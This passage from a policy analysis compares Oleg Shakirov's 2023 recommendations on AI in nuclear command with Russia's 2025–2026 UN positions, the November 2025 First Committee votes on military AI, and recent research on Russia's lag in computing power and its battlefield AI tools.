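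- They should meet regularly to discuss AI in nuclear command and decision-making, and try to include people who work on AI.

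## How do his proposals and later remarks on AI stand in 2026?

The Russian government now asks for some of what Shakirov recommended in 2023, mainly common terminology and more talks. But it wants both on its own terms, and it rejects work on making AI systems interpretable, which he also proposed. There is no evidence that he influenced this position. The government doesn't mention him in either of the UN papers that set it out, and diplomats tend to ask for common terminology and more talks first anyway.

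### Who has used the report

ELN itself has used Shakirov's survey the most. The survey is the source for everything in the Russian column of Saltini's table on AI in nuclear systems except a remark about sending launch orders semi-automatically, which she takes from an American study. For example, she lists day-to-day decision support and combat management as areas where Russia already uses AI, and anyone who cites her for this is relying on Shakirov's reading of Russian journals.

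The only known citation from outside ELN is in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), which compares Chinese and Russian debates about AI in warfare. It cites him for the fact that Russia's Defence Ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022, but leaves him out of its list of earlier research on Chinese and Russian thinking. Puranen and Kukkola had collected Russian military articles from 2014 to 2024 themselves, so they had little need of his bibliography.

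Russia has confirmed the fact they took from Shakirov. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it gave the same year for the concept and included the title, which refers to developing and using weapons systems with AI.

No published criticism of the report is known, though a review in Russian could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Two votes at the UN

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved two resolutions on military AI. Russia and the United States opposed both, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

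The first resolution passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel and North Korea also voted against. The resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and it set up a three-day meeting in 2026 for them to exchange views. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time its delegation warned of a global regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology".

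The second resolution, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It encourages states to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. Klare describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, and considers the American vote consistent with the objection to the first text.

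The vote doesn't show that the United States has given up on human control. In June 2023, Jake Sullivan said the P5 might work towards keeping a "human-in-the-loop", in remarks that Saltini quotes. In 2025, the United States objected to global governance of the technology.

Nine days before the vote, Shakirov (2025) posted on Bluesky about the draft nuclear resolution. He named its six sponsors (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) and quoted a passage urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that use AI. He did not say whether he supported the draft. The commitment sought in the draft was not among his own recommendations, and none of the sponsors had nuclear weapons.

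Klare gives no Russian explanation for the votes. Russia's two UN papers suggest likely reasons, although neither deals with nuclear command. Russia opposes creating new forums for military AI, and the first resolution set up a new meeting. That resolution also asks states to consider ethics, which Russia regards as a distraction from existing law. As for the nuclear resolution, Russia insists that each state should choose its own forms of human control and share information only if it wants to.

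### What Russia accepts and rejects

Russia set out its position in the 2025 submission and again in a June 2026 working paper for the consultations that the first resolution created. In both, it agrees that states should discuss military AI and that existing international law applies to weapons that use it. It also accepts human control as a constraint on such weapons, but sees no case for new bans.

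In the June paper, Russia rejects the idea of "responsible" military AI, which Western states promote. It argues that nobody has agreed who would judge a state's conduct or by what criteria, and that the leading countries would use such standards to hold others back. It also calls the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, "destructive".

Russia interprets human control broadly, and said in 2025 that a state could exercise it "by means other than direct control". Its examples include the ability to intervene and switch a system off, but also testing, limits on the types of target, and supervision of manufacturing. A government could take some of these measures without having anyone approve individual attacks.

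The two papers differ somewhat on where states should talk. In 2025 Russia considered an existing group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons the best forum. In 2026 it still favoured that group for much of the work, but did not object to a wider dialogue, for which it called the UN Disarmament Commission "ideally suited". It opposed a new working group, partly because the UN is short of money. It also wanted decisions by consensus, which would let any state block them.

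### How his recommendations compare

Of Shakirov's proposals, the glossary has the clearest counterpart in Russia's papers. In both, Russia complains that states lack agreed terms, including a definition of AI. In 2025 it wanted a working definition that scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists would all understand. Shakirov had seen the same need within countries as well as between them.

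But the two proposals have different purposes. Shakirov wanted a P5 glossary to improve mutual understanding, while Russia argues that it would be premature even to discuss restrictions until all states share a "basic language". Since Russia also wants consensus, a long argument over definitions could postpone limits indefinitely. A short P5 list would be harder to use for delay, and "human control" would be a good first entry because Russia uses the term so broadly.

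Russia's position partly matches Shakirov's proposal for regular exchanges. Russia is willing to discuss terminology, risks, transparency and confidence-building measures, but it wants to do so in UN bodies open to all states, while Shakirov proposed talks among the P5 governments. Russia objects to small groups that promote "unilateral approaches", such as REAIM, but this objection doesn't clearly rule out talks among the P5. Shakirov also wanted AI practitioners to take part, whereas Russia would give non-governmental participants only an advisory role, strictly within their own field.

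Neither Russian paper mentions non-interference. The closest passage is in the 2025 submission, where the Russian Federation lists security against unauthorised access among the ways to reduce risk. This is advice to a state about protecting its own weapons, whereas Shakirov was asking whether rivals could promise not to attack each other's weapons.

His proposal to learn from other fields how to make AI transparent and interpretable conflicts directly with Russian policy. Russia considers "reliability, explainability and traceability" inappropriate subjects for these talks because they are subjective and not legal terms. Yet it also counts better reliability and testing as forms of human control. A technical exchange on testing may be possible if nobody tries to turn it into a standard.

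The papers contain nothing on how AI in support systems could affect nuclear command. Russia mostly presents the use of AI in support tasks as an advantage, and praises it for logistics, predictive maintenance and threat detection. In 2025 it listed prioritising AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions as a way to minimise risk, whereas Shakirov saw such support systems as a possible source of risk.

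His other ideas fare little better. Russia is willing to discuss the benefits of military AI alongside the risks, but the benefits it names are mostly military efficiency and fewer civilian casualties, not more stable relations between nuclear powers. Russia does not address the threat that AI-enabled drones pose to nuclear forces. "Fear-mapping" loosely resembles the joint study of dangers that the nuclear resolution encourages, but Russia voted against that resolution.

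All of this evidence comes from Russia's statements at the UN, so it doesn't show what the P5 have discussed among themselves since 2023. It does suggest that Shakirov judged his government's limits fairly well. Russia opposes new restrictions in principle, and Saltini's moratorium on high-risk models would be one. At least two of Shakirov's milder steps, however, overlap with what Russia says it wants.

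### Whose view was the post about computing power?

At the end of October 2025, Shakirov wrote on Bluesky that in digital warfare "the power of states and alliances will depend on compute" (computing power) much more than on control of territory or resources. "Alas," he added, Russia "does and will continue to lag behind in this race".

This was mainly a summary of an article he had recommended nine minutes earlier, by Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's General Staff, and Ruslan Pukhov, who directs a Moscow defence think tank. In the English version, *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) write that computing power will determine the power of countries and alliances more than territory or resources will. They also expect Russia to fall behind the leaders in the medium term because it lacks the skills, factories and market size.

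Shakirov had called the article the most informed Russian account of drone warfare to date, so he probably agreed with it. But he offered no evidence of his own, and he was gloomier than Baluyevsky and Pukhov. He left out their view that Russia has the resources and scientific potential to fix the problem if it acts quickly.

Baluyevsky and Pukhov argue that large numbers of cheap drones can watch the front and the area behind it, so armies can no longer gather troops and vehicles in secret. In their view, the side that sees further and strikes faster then has the advantage, and this takes satellites, sensors and networks, all of which need computing power. They expect AI itself to remain secondary for a long time. If they are right about drones, the surprise build-up in the Baltic that worried Buzhinskiy and Shakirov in 2019 would now be much harder to hide.

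They also warn that more computing power could produce much better missile defences, which might undermine nuclear deterrence. That would affect strategic stability even if no state put AI into its nuclear command system. Shakirov did not mention this in his posts.

### What Russia can do with limited computing power

More recent research supports the claim that Russia is behind, but suggests that computing power is only part of the reason. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) blames weak property rights, courts that aren't independent, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. He describes Russian AI products such as GigaChat, the state bank Sber's language model, as niche products for the domestic market, especially the state.

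Kiselev's most telling example is Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have won the deal, because of sanctions and because no global corporation would want Russian state agencies to have access to its data. So people from Russia's technology industry can build large computing businesses, but have done so outside Russia.

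Russia is far behind in the AI race but still uses AI in war. Kateryna Bondar examined Russian military software for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which is undated but covers events up to autumn 2025. She found that Russia had shifted its effort from one all-inclusive command network to smaller tools for particular battlefield tasks. One of them, Glaz/Groza, takes a target's coordinates from drone footage and calculates how artillery should aim at it. This cuts the time between detecting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

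Open-weight models help Russia get around its limits. Their developers publish the trained model, so others can run and modify it without repeating the original training, which usually needs the most computing power. In her summary, Bondar states that Russian developers already adapt such models, including the French Mistral, the Chinese Qwen and the American LLaMA, for military use. She is more cautious in the body of the study, where she documents Russian startups and research groups using these models and writes that the military "will likely" draw on the same tools. She also reports that the armed forces have no certified AI tools for text analysis in operational use.

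Russian AI increasingly depends on Chinese models because domestic chips and software lag behind, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. This is awkward for the government, whose 2019 AI strategy made technological sovereignty a principle.

Bondar's findings also bring parts of Shakirov's 2023 survey up to date, although she studied conventional forces, not nuclear ones. CSIS reports that Russian specialists consider AI for recognising images, radar returns and other signals fairly mature, and that some of it is already usable in the field. They say language processing is still in early research. If the nuclear forces follow the same pattern, the radar processing that the writers in Shakirov's survey wanted for early warning is much closer to being usable than software that could help commanders make sense of contradictory reports.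 In the Russian plans Bondar describes, AI makes forecasts and recommendations, and the commander still decides.

She also found that poor organisation held back Russia's larger command systems more than technology did. State research institutes set up to develop missiles and other hardware are slow at developing software, and officials still collect system requirements partly through paper questionnaires, problems that more computing power would not fix.

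Shakirov has made no known public comment on AI or its governance in 2026, and he rarely mentioned it in the autumn of 2025. Apart from the posts about the UN draft and digital warfare, he noted that Ruwiki, a Russian alternative to Wikipedia, uses AI, and joked that the Washington metro made him think about "AI-driven, battlefield-proven solutions to everyday problems". He may have said more on his Telegram channel, which English-language news coverage could easily miss.
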